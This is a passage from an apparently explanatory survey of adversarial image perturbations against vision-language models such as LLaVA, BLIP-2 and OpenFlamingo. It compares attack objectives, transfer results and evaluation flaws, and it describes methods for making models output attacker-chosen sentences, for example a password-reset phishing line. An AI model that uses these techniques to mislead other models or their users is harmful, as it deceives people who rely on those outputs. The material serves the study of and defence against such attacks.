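The attacker adds each noise pattern to the image, asks the question again, and checks whether the new answer is closer to the target sentence. If one pattern raises S by 0.04 and another lowers it by 0.02, the next change to the image moves towards the first pattern and, half as strongly, away from the second. A pattern that doesn't change the answer contributes nothing, so the method gets little information when the image is still far from the target. Zhao and colleagues started MF-tt from images that MF-ii had perturbed, and kept the total change within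 one budget.

### Higher similarity, worse transfer

They first tested the attack on the surrogate models. They paired each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs with a random MSCOCO caption as its target, then perturbed the photographs with a budget of 8/255. The table shows how similar the resulting images were to their target captions, as measured by the surrogate used in the attack.

| Surrogate | Clean photograph | Generated picture of the target | MF-ii | MF-it |
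|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ResNet-50) | 0.094 | 0.261 | 0.239 | 0.576 |
| CLIP (ViT-B/32) | 0.142 | 0.313 | 0.302 | 0.570 |
| BLIP | 0.138 | 0.286 | 0.277 | 0.679 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.037 | 0.302 | 0.294 | 0.502 |
| ALBEF | 0.063 | 0.098 | 0.091 | 0.451 |

MF-it looks far better here. On CLIP ViT-B/32 it scores 0.570, while MF-ii scores 0.302, slightly below the target image's own score.

The order reversed when they sent the images to other models. This table gives the similarity between the victim's answer and the target sentence, averaged over five CLIP text encoders. UniDiffuser generates text from images and images from text, Img2Prompt turns an image into a text prompt for a separate language model, and MiniGPT-4 is a conversational model much like LLaVA.

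| Victim | Clean | MF-it | MF-ii | MF-ii, then MF-tt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 0.450 | 0.483 | 0.755 | 0.846 |
| UniDiffuser | 0.402 | 0.656 | 0.700 | 0.743 |
| Img2Prompt | 0.461 | 0.470 | 0.476 | 0.791 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.452 | 0.483 | 0.543 | 0.638 |
| LLaVA | 0.388 | 0.397 | 0.400 | 0.542 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.417 | 0.443 | 0.522 | 0.614 |

MF-ii is ahead on all six victims, and the reversal is clear on four of them. On the other two, LLaVA and Img2Prompt, the lead means little because neither attack moved the answers by more than 0.015. On LLaVA, MF-it is slightly ahead under two of the five text encoders.

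The count may instead be three. The MF-it results for BLIP and BLIP-2 are identical to three decimal places, both on average and under each of the five text encoders. The two models differ in size by a factor of sixteen and have different scores for clean images, so this is almost certainly a copying error. It is impossible to tell which row is correct, so the much-quoted comparison on BLIP-2, 0.543 against 0.483, could be wrong. Zhao and colleagues also don't specify which surrogate produced the transferred images. They used both CLIP and BLIP as surrogates, so BLIP's rise to 0.755 may not be a black-box result.

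UniDiffuser and MiniGPT-4 show the same ordering without these two rows. *Chain of Attack* (Xie, Bie and colleagues, 2024) also reports it for the small captioner SmallCap, where MF-ii scored 65.8 and MF-it 55.8 on the same measure multiplied by 100. The order reversed on ViECap, a captioner built on GPT-2, where MF-it scored 77.0 and MF-ii 75.4. MF-ii still came out ahead when a language model judged the same captions, so this exception depends on the measure, but the advantage of an image target evidently varies a good deal with the victim model.

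### What the victim's answers add

Adding MF-tt raised the score on every victim, especially where transfer alone had failed. Img2Prompt went from 0.476 to 0.791 and LLaVA from 0.400 to 0.542. These models were therefore not robust to changes of 8/255. Attacks guided only by the surrogate's signal had missed the perturbations that mislead them.

The size of the improvement is harder to trust. MF-tt maximises similarity to the target under a CLIP text encoder, and CLIP text encoders also score the results, so the attack optimises nearly the same quantity used to evaluate it. MF-it and MF-ii don't have this advantage. For most victims, the test also used only one question, "what is the content of this image?". Zhao and colleagues show conversations in which MiniGPT-4 maintains a false description through several follow-up questions, such as describing a monkey with a lightsaber as an astronaut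 on a horse, but these are selected examples without a success rate.

Queries also require a lot of compute. The transfer and query experiments together took 2,448 GPU-hours, compared with 126 for the tests on surrogates. The surrogate was still useful alongside queries. When Zhao and colleagues divided a fixed budget between the transfer and query attacks on UniDiffuser, a mixture did better than either alone.

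### Overfitting, word order and the gap

Why should an image that matches the sentence better on the surrogate match it worse elsewhere? Zhao and colleagues suggest overfitting. For a small perturbation δ, the victim's objective Lᵥ changes by roughly

Lᵥ(x + δ) − Lᵥ(x) ≈ ∇Lᵥ(x) · δ

so a perturbation helps only as far as it points along the victim's gradient as well as the surrogate's. Yu and colleagues make this argument for retrieval models, and think the risk is greater when the attack works on the match between image and text, because that match is so particular to each model. It's a plausible account, but their attacks were untargeted and they did not compare MF-it with MF-ii.

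Attributing the result to overfitting also comes close to restating it. A search that overfits should reach a point after which more rounds improve the surrogate's score but hurt transfer. Xie and colleagues saw no such point on UniDiffuser with their own attack, which scored 61.8 after 10 rounds, 73.7 after 50 and 75.2 after 100. Their objective only partly resembles MF-it, so this doesn't rule out overfitting. Running MF-it for different numbers of rounds would be an easy test, but Zhao and colleagues don't report one.

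They first tried MF-ii for a different reason. They suspected that these models' weakness with word order would make a text embedding an imprecise target.

This can't explain much of the reversal, because the score comes from CLIP's text encoders, which share the weakness. MF-it's images also mostly failed to elicit the right words in any order. The picture that MF-ii uses may have the same problem, since image generators often use CLIP's embedding space to interpret prompts.

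The remaining explanation concerns where the embeddings lie. Even after CLIP's contrastive training, image vectors and text vectors occupy separate regions of the shared space. Researchers call this the modality gap, and usually measure it as the distance between the average image vector and the average text vector:

gap = ‖ (1/n) Σᵢ E(xᵢ) − (1/n) Σᵢ T(tᵢ) ‖

The gap is visible in the surrogate results above. On CLIP ViT-B/32, a picture generated from a sentence has a cosine similarity of 0.313 to that sentence, an angle of about 72°. An unrelated photograph is at about 82°, so having the right content reduces the angle by only about 10°. MF-it's images are at about 55°, closer to the sentence than the pictures generated from it.

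Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, explain why training tolerates this. Suppose every image lies at the same distance G from the plane that contains the sentences, in a direction that has nothing to do with content. The squared distance between image i and sentence j is then dᵢⱼ² + G², where dᵢⱼ is the difference in content. The contrastive loss compares terms of the form

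exp( −(dᵢⱼ² + G²)/τ ) / Σₖ exp( −(dᵢₖ² + G²)/τ )

and the factor exp(−G²/τ) appears above and below the line, so it cancels. The loss is the same for a gap of any size. They also prove, under certain assumptions, that training leaves the gap in place. The two encoders start out with their vectors in two tight, separate clusters. Early training flattens each cluster along the line between them. After that, the pull from matching pairs and the push from mismatched ones balance in that direction, and learning continues only in the others.

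Researchers disagree about what causes the modality gap, though only its existence matters to an attacker. *Two Effects, One Trigger* (2024) found that a gap appears even in models that start without one, and that the contrastive loss can narrow it. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists other proposed causes, including the temperature, too little training, and an imbalance in the information that images and captions carry. Larger models don't remove the gap, but *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) found that it shrank as either encoder grew, apart from a small rise at the largest sizes.

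### The closest point to the sentence

A two-dimensional example shows how the gap could affect an attack. The horizontal coordinate represents content and the vertical coordinate represents modality, with sentences at height 0 and images at height 4. "A dog" is at (0, 0) and "a sports car" at (3, 0), while a photograph of a dog is at (0, 4) and one of a sports car at (3, 4). Each photograph is 4 units from its own sentence and 5 from the other, so retrieval works perfectly despite the gap.

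The attacker starts with the dog photograph, wants "a sports car", and has a pixel budget that allows the embedding to move 2.5 units.

| Image | Position | Distance to "a sports car" | Distance below the real images | Progress from dog to car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog photograph | (0, 4) | 5.00 | 0 | 0% |
| Car photograph | (3, 4) | 4.00 | 0 | 100% |
| After MF-ii | (2.5, 4) | 4.03 | 0 | 83% |
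| After MF-it | (1.5, 2) | 2.50 | 2 | 50% |
| After MF-it with no limit | (3, 0) | 0.00 | 4 | 100% |

MF-ii moves sideways along the line of real images, while MF-it moves straight towards the sentence, mostly across the gap. MF-it finishes much closer to the sentence than a real car photograph does, but covers only half the distance in content. With no limit, it would land exactly on the sentence, 4 units from any natural image. Another model has learned to interpret images at height 4, and there is no reason to expect it to interpret a point at height 2 or 0 in the same way.

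The pattern matches the surrogate results, where MF-ii fell just short of the generated picture and MF-it far exceeded it. The match is suggestive, but an example with four points in a plane proves nothing about a space with hundreds of dimensions, and its proportions were chosen to make the effect large.

A proper test of whether the gap explains MF-it's weaker transfer would shift every text vector by the difference between the two averages. This would move "a sports car" from (3, 0) to (3, 4), which is exactly the target that MF-ii uses. If MF-it then transferred as well as MF-ii, the gap would be the explanation. Zhao and colleagues did not try this. Chowers and colleagues make the same sort of shift for another purpose, and find that it makes many models less likely to change their output under noise or rewording, without loss of accuracy. Their result supports the idea that the gap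 matters for robustness, but it does not directly test whether an attack transfers to a different model.

The reversal and the gap are measured results, but the link between them is conjecture. Overfitting is also conjecture, and word order is the least likely of the three explanations for the scores.

### Chain of Attack: a target between text and image

If the text target is too far from real images and the picture misses some of what the sentence means, an attacker might combine them. Chain of Attack does this with a weighted average,

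F* = α · E(G(t*)) + (1 − α) · T(t*)

In the flat map, α = 0.5 would put the target at (3, 2), halfway across the gap. Xie and colleagues also build a vector F from the clean image and a caption of it, and a vector F′ from the perturbed image and its current caption, which a separate captioning model rewrites in every round. Leaving out a constant margin, the attacker looks for

max cos(F′, F*) − β · cos(F′, F)

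The second term pushes the image away from its original meaning. Before these steps, GPT-4 removes anything from the target sentence that a picture could not show. For example, it shortens "the little girl is taking tennis lesson to learn how to play" to "the little girl is taking tennis lesson".

The chain of captions is less of a departure than it looks. A caption is a string of words, so no gradient passes back through it to the pixels. If one ignores the rescaling of vectors to length 1, the part of the first term that the pixels can change is proportional to

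α · (MF-ii objective) + (1 − α) · (MF-it objective)

The attack is thus mainly a blend of the two earlier signals plus a push away from the clean image. The next table shows its results. The answer scores are CLIP similarities times 100. The judge is a language model that scores an answer 1 if it matches the target, 0.5 if it is wrong in some other way, and 0 if it still fits the original image.

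| Victim | Clean, answer score | MF-it | MF-ii | Chain of Attack | Judge: MF-it | Judge: MF-ii | Judge: Chain of Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViECap | 44.2 | 77.0 | 75.4 | 82.3 | 69.3 | 76.6 | 98.4 |
| SmallCap | 48.1 | 55.8 | 65.8 | 67.2 | 22.1 | 47.1 | 56.8 |
| UniDiffuser | 40.2 | 65.6 | 70.0 | 75.2 | 80.2 | 90.0 | 94.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 7B | 44.6 | 44.7 | 44.9 | 48.7 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 14.5 |
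| LLaVA-1.5, 13B | 44.3 | 44.6 | 45.2 | 45.8 | 2.7 | 3.6 | 12.3 |

Chain of Attack has the highest score in every row, but part of its lead comes from tuning. The best α was 0.1 for ViECap, 0.3 for UniDiffuser, 0.5 for the smaller LLaVA and 0.7 for SmallCap, and the main reported scores match those at the best α for each victim. An attacker with no feedback from the victim couldn't choose α this way. With α fixed at 0.5, the attack still beats MF-ii on all four models, by 1 point on SmallCap and by 4 to 5 on the others. The UniDiffuser baselines are identical to those Zhao and colleagues published the year before, which suggests that Xie and colleagues reused those figures and perhaps used different targets.

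Mixing the two embeddings by itself raised MF-ii's score on UniDiffuser only from 70.0 to 71.3. Updating the captions added 2.5 points, and pushing away from the clean image added another 1.4. The mixture is the part that would bear on the gap, so these results are weak support for it. Text guidance returned in *SGHA-Attack* (2026), which used the target sentence to select among generated reference pictures.

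On LLaVA, the judge's 14.5% needs a second look. The judge found that 28.4% of the answers no longer described the original image. If the 14.5% follows the published formula, in which an answer that is merely wrong counts half, then the share s that actually matched the target satisfies

s + ½ (28.4 − s) = 14.5

which gives s = 0.6%. For the 13-billion-parameter version it is 0.3%. Chain of Attack made LLaVA wrong more often than its predecessors did, and almost never made it produce the chosen sentence. A larger budget barely helped, since quadrupling it to 32/255 raised the smaller model's answer score from 48.7 to 49.3. Whatever stopped these attacks on LLaVA, it wasn't a shortage of room to change the pixels.

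### Replace-then-Perturb: a target made from the source image

Another disadvantage of a generated picture of the target is that everything in it differs from the original. In *Replace-then-Perturb*, Jang, Lyu and colleagues (2024) consider a photograph of a desk with books, pencils and an apple, where the attacker wants the model to see a baseball in place of the apple. Optimising the whole image to match the words "a baseball" may produce the answer the attacker wants to "what is this?", but the model then gives odd answers about the rest of the desk. In one test, the attacker wanted the model to see a number in the photograph as a safety helmet, and the text target led the model to report a person's head underneath.

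Their method edits the photograph before attacking it:

1. A segmentation model finds the apple from its name and masks it.
2. An image generator fills the hole with a baseball and leaves the rest of the picture alone.
3. The attacker perturbs the original photograph until its patch tokens resemble those of the edited one.

With P for the patch tokens and x* for the edited picture, the last step is

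min ‖ P(x + δ) − P(x*) ‖

The target now lies among real images and close to the starting point, so the perturbation has less far to go.

Jang and colleagues wrote 1,001 questions about 100 images to measure the effect on LLaVA-1.5. An attack succeeds on a question if LLaVA's answer is at least as close to a reference answer for the edited image as to a reference answer for the original. Five models, including GPT-4o, supplied the reference answers. The figures below use shared words to measure closeness and are averages over the five sets of references.

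| Budget | Text target | Edited picture, same search | Edited picture, Contrastive-Adv |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0.429 | 0.410 | 0.440 |
| 8/255 | 0.482 | 0.461 | 0.518 |
| 16/255 | 0.504 | 0.515 | 0.578 |
| 32/255 | 0.513 | 0.540 | 0.587 |
| 64/255 | 0.508 | 0.545 | 0.592 |

With the same search method, the edited image is a worse target than the text at the two small budgets and only slightly better at 16/255. It compares more favorably on measures of meaning. Under one sentence-comparison model, with a majority vote over the references, it scored 0.509 at 16/255, against 0.473 for the text target.

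Most of the improvement comes from Contrastive-Adv, Jang and colleagues' own search method, which matches randomly flipped, rotated and resized versions of the pictures and pushes the patch tokens away from those of the clean image. They did not run the text target with it, so the last column reflects both a better target and a better search. With the edited picture and an unchanged objective, other standard methods scored from 0.410 to 0.543 at 16/255, a much wider range than the difference between the two targets. This is a reason to doubt that the choice of signal always matters more than the choice of optimiser.

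The scoring rule is also badly suited to the main claim. About half the questions concern parts of the picture that the edit doesn't change, so their two reference answers should agree. If they agree exactly, every reply ties and earns full marks, even a wrong one. The score therefore can't reliably show whether the attack kept the rest of the picture intact, and the only evidence that it did is a handful of examples. The comparison with the text target also doesn't isolate the effect of using an edited picture, because the text target acts on the class token and the edited picture acts on the patch tokens.

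## 2023–2025: optimising the model's answer, and why it fails on other questions and tasks

Most of the 2023 attacks described so far match vectors inside a surrogate and rely on this to change the victim's text. An attacker who has the victim's weights can optimise the text directly using the output loss, which controls the answer more precisely than any embedding signal.

### The loss on each token

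To score a target answer ŷ, the attacker gives the model the image, the question and the whole target, then reads off the probability of each target token after the ones before it. The output loss adds up the negative logarithms:

L = −Σₗ log p( ŷₗ | ŷ₁ … ŷₗ₋₁, question, x + δ )

Suppose the target is "reset your password", with one token per word, and the image shows a horse. The model might give the three words probabilities of 0.0001, 0.2 and 0.6. Their losses are 9.2, 1.6 and 0.5, for a total of 11.3. Most of the loss comes from "reset", because "your password" is fairly likely to follow it whatever the image shows.

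If the attacker gets the total loss below log 2 (about 0.69), the product of the target tokens' probabilities is above one half. Each probability must then also be above one half, so a model that always picks the most likely token will write the target, which no embedding signal can guarantee.

An untargeted attack instead raises the loss on a correct answer, which gives a weaker guarantee of success. A single improbable token can make the total loss arbitrarily large, and the model may still describe the picture correctly in other words.

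### Captions and answers under tiny budgets

Schlarmann and Hein (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, tried both versions on OpenFlamingo, an open nine-billion-parameter model that combines CLIP's vision encoder with the language model MPT-7B. They assumed an honest user who gives the model an image from a malicious source. The user must not notice the change, so the attacks used a perturbation budget of 1/255 or 4/255.

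The table shows their untargeted results on 1,000 examples from each dataset. OK-VQA questions need outside knowledge, and VizWiz questions come from blind people who photographed something and asked about it.

| Dataset | Measure | Clean | 1/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSCOCO | CIDEr | 84.0 | 9.6 | 1.7 |
| Flickr30K | CIDEr | 59.6 | 7.5 | 1.2 |
| OK-VQA | Accuracy (%) | 34.7 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
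| VizWiz | Accuracy (%) | 17.9 | 3.1 | 2.1 |

For comparison, Schlarmann and Hein shuffled human captions among the MSCOCO images and got an average CIDEr score of 3.0. The model's captions at 4/255 scored lower, so they fitted their images worse than human captions written for other images. Each search had lowered the probability of only one human caption, but CIDEr compares the model's caption with all the human captions for that image, so the model had not simply switched to another correct wording. It captioned one picture of grazing horses "A giraffe in an enclosure is attempting to drink from a bucket".

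Targeted attacks needed larger perturbations. The model wrote "Please reset your password" for 51.7% of images at 1/255 and for all of them at 4/255. For the longer sentence "A person suffers severe side effects after vaccination", the rates were 4.0% and 83.8%. Chain of Attack, which had no access to LLaVA's weights, had almost never made LLaVA write its target sentence at 8/255.

Targeted attacks also needed a much longer search. In a test on 100 images at 1/255, 100 rounds lowered CIDEr to 19.4, but only 12% of targeted attacks had succeeded by then, compared with 83% after 5,000 rounds. A short search can therefore make the output loss look like a weaker signal than it is.

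Schlarmann and Hein concluded that any deployed vision-language model needs countermeasures against adversarial attacks. But they tested each image with the same prompt they had used to optimise it, so their results don't show whether the attacks work when the user asks something else.

### What the search fits

The output loss is computed for one question, and a different question can make the language model use different parts of the image. Making "unknown" likely after one question therefore doesn't necessarily make it likely after another. The same problem applies to new tasks, because for a model that writes text, a new task is mostly a new kind of prompt. The gradient also passes through every layer of the language model, so the optimisation can exploit quirks of its weights that another language model doesn't share.

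*An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies* (Luo, Gu and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of changing the prompt. They perturbed MSCOCO images, with a budget of 16/255, to make the model reply "unknown" to every prompt, and counted only exact matches. The test prompts included questions that could apply to any picture, questions about the specific picture, and requests for a one-word label or a caption. When they optimised the perturbation on a single prompt, OpenFlamingo wrote "unknown" in 22% of all tests and only 5% of the captioning tests.

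In a separate untargeted test, images optimised on one prompt still changed the model's reply to other prompts 61% of the time. The test counted any change in wording as a success, so 61% overstates the damage, but the disruption evidently carried over better than a chosen answer did.

### CroPA: searching against changing prompts

The simplest remedy is to add up the loss over several prompts. With ten, success on OpenFlamingo rose from 22% to 62%. Luo and colleagues' own method, the Cross-Prompt Attack or CroPA, also changes the prompts during the search:

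min over δ, max over η:  L( x + δ, q + η, target )

Here q stands for the vectors that represent the prompt's words, and η is a change to those vectors. Within the usual pixel budget, the search repeats these steps:

1. It picks one of the prompts at random.
2. It changes the image slightly to make the target more likely.
3. At set intervals, it changes the prompt's vectors slightly to make the target less likely.

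The attacker discards the altered prompts at the end and keeps only the image. Adversarial training of a classifier has the same structure, except that it keeps the model's weights and discards the perturbed images.

A first-order approximation shows what the extra step does. If every number in q moves by a small amount h in the direction that raises the loss, the loss becomes roughly

L(q) + h · ‖∇L(q)‖₁

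where the last factor is the sum of the absolute sensitivities of the loss to each number in the prompt. Take two images that both have a loss of 0.5 on the written prompt, one with a total sensitivity of 10 and the other with 100. With h = 0.01, their losses rise to 0.6 and 1.5. The ordinary search has no preference between them, but CroPA prefers the first, whose effect depends less on how the user phrases the question.

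The next table gives the success rates (%) over all four kinds of prompt.

| Prompts in the search | OpenFlamingo, fixed prompts | OpenFlamingo, CroPA | BLIP-2, fixed prompts | BLIP-2, CroPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 44 | 34 | 60 |
| 5 | 56 | 70 | 58 | 82 |
| 10 | 62 | 74 | 71 | 86 |
| 50 | 57 | 75 | 70 | 90 |
| 100 | 60 | 77 | 69 | 92 |

With fixed prompts, using more than about ten brings no further benefit. CroPA does better with five prompts than the fixed-prompt version does with 100.

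Luo and colleagues do not explicitly say that they kept the test prompts separate from those used in the search. Their published lists contain hundreds of prompts, so an image optimised on ten was probably tested mostly on new ones. If overlap were inflating the fixed-prompt results, they would probably also improve between ten and 100 prompts, but they do not.

The CroPA paper offers a t-SNE plot of prompt embeddings as an explanation. In the plot, CroPA's altered prompts cover a larger area than two sets of real prompts combined, but t-SNE distorts areas and distances, so this is weak evidence. In a more informative check, the word nearest to each altered vector was always the original word, so CroPA had explored versions of the prompt that no ordinary rewording would reach.

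The gains were uneven across tasks and targets. On OpenFlamingo with ten prompts, CroPA's success rate was 98% on questions about the specific picture but only 34% on captioning. The overall rate was 87% when the target was "metaphor" and 55% when it was "not sure", although "not sure" is a more natural reply to a question. Neither the target's length nor its frequency explained the differences between targets. Halving the perturbation budget to 8/255 cut the overall rate for "unknown" from 74% to 45%, only six points above fixed prompts.

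Mittal, Pandey and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting CroPA*, repeated the experiments and confirmed the main claims, including that the fixed version still does worse than CroPA when given extra prompts. They also found CroPA especially weak on classification and captioning. Their first improvement returns to an older signal by matching the image's vision-encoder features to those of a generated picture of the target before the CroPA search begins, much as MF-ii does. They report that this raises the success rate substantially, which suggests that the output loss alone often leads the search to a poor solution.

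CroPA did little to improve transfer between models. Images optimised on BLIP-2 made InstructBLIP write "unknown" 8% of the time, and the rate in the other direction was 6%. Mittal and colleagues describe the two models as having similar vision encoders but different language models. Luo and colleagues found rates near zero between models with very different designs. A large 2024 study found that images optimised on one open model's answers rarely affected other models.

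### QAVA: the same questions with another signal

CroPA keeps the output loss and changes how the search treats prompts. *QAVA* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) also changes the supervision signal, which makes it possible to separate the effects of the two changes. Its experiments mainly use InstructBLIP, which has a module called the Q-Former between the vision encoder and the language model. The Q-Former takes 257 image vectors together with the user's question and condenses them into 32 vectors for the language model.

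QAVA pushes those 32 vectors away from their clean values. If Q(x, q) is the Q-Former's output, the attacker looks for

max Σ_q mean( ( Q(x + δ, q) − Q(x, q) )² )

where the sum runs over a set of questions. The attacker needs no correct answers and never runs the language model, which reduced memory use by about 80%.

The questions were a random sample from a pool of more than 200,000, so most had nothing to do with the image. Zhang and colleagues then asked 50 real questions about each of 32 images. The perturbation budget was 8/255. The table gives InstructBLIP's accuracy (%), which was 78.0 on clean images. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

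| Questions in the search | Output loss | Q-Former signal |
|---|---|---|
| The 50 test questions | 42.4 | 44.4 |
| 1 random question | 62.8 | 45.7 |
| 5 random questions | 58.5 | 43.6 |
| 10 random questions | 57.6 | 44.9 |
| 25 random questions | 54.5 | 44.1 |

The output loss is slightly stronger when the attacker knows the test questions. Otherwise, the Q-Former signal with one irrelevant question lowers accuracy more than the output loss with 25. The difference is larger on questions whose answer is neither a number nor yes or no, because a guess is less likely to be right. On these, accuracy fell from 67.0% to 33.7% with the output loss and 25 random questions, and to 20.2% with the Q-Former signal.

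Using questions that another model wrote for the image improved the Q-Former attack only slightly, lowering the score from 44.9% to 43.3%. Zhang and colleagues say they can't yet explain why irrelevant questions work so well. The simplest explanation is that the perturbation damages what the Q-Former extracts from the image for nearly any question, so the attacker's choice of question matters little.

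The adversarial images also worked on other datasets and tasks. Images optimised on ten random questions from a different dataset lowered accuracy on VizWiz from 33.1% to 10.7%, while optimising an output loss on the exact test question lowered it to 10.5%. When Zhang and colleagues asked InstructBLIP to caption images optimised on ten random questions, its CIDEr score fell from 160.5 to 71.4 with the output loss and to 16.9 with the Q-Former signal.

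The Q-Former signal did more damage than the output loss on all four versions of InstructBLIP, by 10 to 15 points, but the output loss did more damage on two of the four versions of BLIP-2. Those comparisons used 25 questions for the output loss and ten for the Q-Former signal, though the first table suggests that the extra questions would add little to the Q-Former signal's effect.

Adversarial images transferred better between models that share components. Images optimised on a version of BLIP-2 lowered one InstructBLIP model's accuracy to 44.9%, the same as images optimised on that InstructBLIP model itself. LLaVA has a different encoder from InstructBLIP and no Q-Former. Images optimised on InstructBLIP lowered LLaVA's accuracy only from 78.3% to between 64% and 69%, even with two standard techniques for improving transfer.

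### CRAFT: four tasks at once

Captioning and question answering both produce sentences. Models such as Florence-2, OFA and UnifiedIO-2 can also draw boxes around objects, according to the instruction they receive. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *One Object, Multiple Lies*, built a benchmark called CrossVLAD to test whether one perturbed image could mislead such a model on every task. It contains 3,000 MSCOCO images, and the attacker has to turn a given object into another, such as a cat into a dog. The attack must pass four tests:

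- In captioning, the caption has to mention a dog and no cat.
- In detection, the model has to draw a box labelled "dog" where the cat is.
- In region categorisation, the model receives the cat's box and has to call its contents a dog.
- In localisation, the model has to return the cat's position when asked to find a dog.

Two boxes count as the same place if their overlap is more than 60% of the total area they cover. Each of the four tests gives 1 or 0, and the benchmark multiplies the results, so an attack that fails one test fails overall. The share of images that pass all four cannot exceed the success rate on the hardest task.

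Earlier studies usually reported a separate rate for each task, which can hide this. The table gives success rates (%) on Florence-2 with a perturbation budget of 16/255 and full access to the model.

| Signal | Captioning | Detection | Region categorisation | Localisation | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target text (MF-it) | 32.0 | 18.4 | 27.7 | 38.7 | 13.9 |
| Target image (MF-ii) | 57.1 | 33.2 | 50.1 | 46.2 | 26.4 |
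| Output loss on captioning | 93.5 | 24.1 | 34.6 | 29.6 | 21.3 |
| Output loss on detection | 45.1 | 82.7 | 68.3 | 51.8 | 31.6 |
| Output loss on region categorisation | 52.3 | 54.8 | 70.3 | 72.4 | 42.0 |
| Output loss on localisation | 24.4 | 25.7 | 27.7 | 73.6 | 15.3 |
| CRAFT | 76.5 | 56.5 | 84.9 | 64.9 | 47.1 |

The output loss on captioning changed the caption almost every time but rarely changed what the detector found. An attack on captioning succeeds if the caption contains a different word, which a perturbation anywhere in the image can cause, while an attack on detection has to produce the wrong label at the right place. MF-it and MF-ii have a similar weakness because they match the image as a whole and don't attach the new identity to the object.

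CRAFT, the method that Zhao and colleagues propose, works on the object's own patch tokens. It divides the coordinates of the object's box by the size of a patch to find which tokens the box covers. It then compares those tokens, F, with text embeddings of category names and minimises

max( 0, cos(F, other categories) − cos(F, target category) + τ )

The loss reaches zero once the region is closer to "dog" than to the other categories by a margin τ.

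Most of the improvement came from restricting the signal to the region. With only the target category and no others to push away from, the attack succeeded on all four tasks 17.0% of the time using whole-image features and 46.0% using the region's tokens. Adding every other category raised the region's rate only to 47.1%. Adding just the original category lowered it to 32.8%, which Zhao and colleagues don't explain. Boxes from an ordinary object detector gave 45%, so the attack doesn't depend on perfect boxes.

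CRAFT also led on OFA, with 28.6% against 8.7% for the next best attack, and on UnifiedIO-2, with 48.5% against 9.8%. But CRAFT's UnifiedIO-2 figures can't all be right. It reportedly fooled at least three tasks on 65.2% of images and all four on 48.5%. That implies an average of at least 2.44 successes per image, but the four task rates add to only 2.40.

### Whether the signal is to blame

The output loss on region categorisation came within about five points of CRAFT, so the choice of task mattered more than whether the loss targeted an output or a feature. The search may also have failed to get the most out of the output loss, because on region categorisation itself CRAFT reached 84.9%, compared with 70.3% for the loss that optimises that answer directly. All the attacks ran for 100 rounds, and Schlarmann and Hein had found, at a much smaller budget, that targeted output attacks were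 far from finished after that many.

Zhao and colleagues didn't test the obvious alternative to CRAFT, an output loss summed over all four tasks, which is the equivalent of using several prompts. Their results show that optimising one task's answer is a poor way to change all four, but they don't show whether optimising all four answers together would work.

The evidence is better on unseen questions. With one prompt, CroPA doubled the success rate on OpenFlamingo while still optimising the output loss, so some of the original failure came from the way the search used its prompt. But in the fixed-prompt version, going from ten prompts to 100 did not help, and in the QAVA experiments the output loss with 25 questions still did about ten points worse than the Q-Former signal with one. A shortage of prompts can't explain that gap, at least on InstructBLIP. The exceptions on BLIP-2 suggest that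 the gap depends on how the model is built.

Pushing the Q-Former's vectors away from their clean values can ruin an answer, but it can't make the model output a specific reply, such as "unknown". An attacker who wants that still needs the output loss or some other target.

Transfer to other models is the hardest case to judge. Luo and colleagues optimised each image on one model, so their 8% could reflect the signal, the single surrogate or the requirement to produce an exact word. QAVA's images transferred easily from BLIP-2 to InstructBLIP, but they only had to make the answers wrong. The output loss does have a structural disadvantage, because it can fit quirks of the language model's weights that a signal computed before the language model can't. Such a signal can still fit those of the vision encoder, as the weak results on LLaVA show.

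## 2024–2025: from the class token to the patch tokens

LLaVA has no Q-Former, so an attacker who wants a signal like QAVA's must take it from either the class token or the patch tokens of the vision encoder. Neither was consistently stronger in the 2022 tests on retrieval models, where the class token was the weaker signal on ALBEF but the stronger one on TCL. For models that write text, there is good reason to expect the patch tokens to be the stronger signal.

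### What CLIP trains and what LLaVA reads

CLIP's contrastive loss depends on an image only through its class token. The last layer's patch tokens don't affect the loss, and those of earlier layers affect it only by influencing the class token. LLaVA's language model receives only patch tokens, so an attack that matches CLIP embeddings, such as MF-ii, optimises a vector that LLaVA never uses. The attack can still mislead LLaVA, but only because the pixel changes that alter the class token also alter some patch tokens.

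A small example shows how much the two can differ. Suppose an image has four patches, each described by one number, and a summary that is their weighted average.

| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 | Patch 4 | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight in the summary | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | |
| Clean image | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 3.2 |
| Attack on the summary | 8 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 7.4 |
| Attack on the patches | 2 | 10 | 3 | 5 | 3.2 |

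The attack on the summary more than doubles it by changing one patch, but a text-writing model would still receive the other three patches unchanged. The attack on the patches changes three of the four without changing the summary. Following the summary's gradient does not steer a search toward this second attack, because patch 1 affects the summary seven times as much as any other patch.

Real encoders are less extreme because self-attention spreads a change in one token to the others. How much the mismatch matters for an attack has to be measured experimentally.

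### One public encoder, more than 20 victims

Hu, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *As Firm As Their Foundations*, tested whether a public CLIP encoder is enough to attack models built on CLIP when the attacker doesn't know what those models do. Their attack, Patch Representation Misalignment (PRM), looks for

min Σₗ Σₚ cos( fₗₚ(x + δ), fₗₚ(x) )

where fₗₚ is token p at layer l. The inner sum runs over the class token and all the patch tokens, so the class token is one term among many. An attacker who doesn't know the task can't know which part of the picture matters, and this signal damages all of it. They chose the cosine because CLIP's training compares directions, which suggests that the direction of a vector carries more of its meaning than its length does.

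The attack was tested on more than 20 models for segmentation, object detection, captioning and question answering. LLaVA and OpenFlamingo use a larger CLIP encoder than the one Hu and colleagues attacked, but at a perturbation budget of 8/255, LLaVA's CIDEr score still fell from 106.9 to 57.0 and OpenFlamingo's from 87.3 to 45.3. An attack that maximised the Euclidean distance between clean and perturbed features only reduced LLaVA's score to 101.1.

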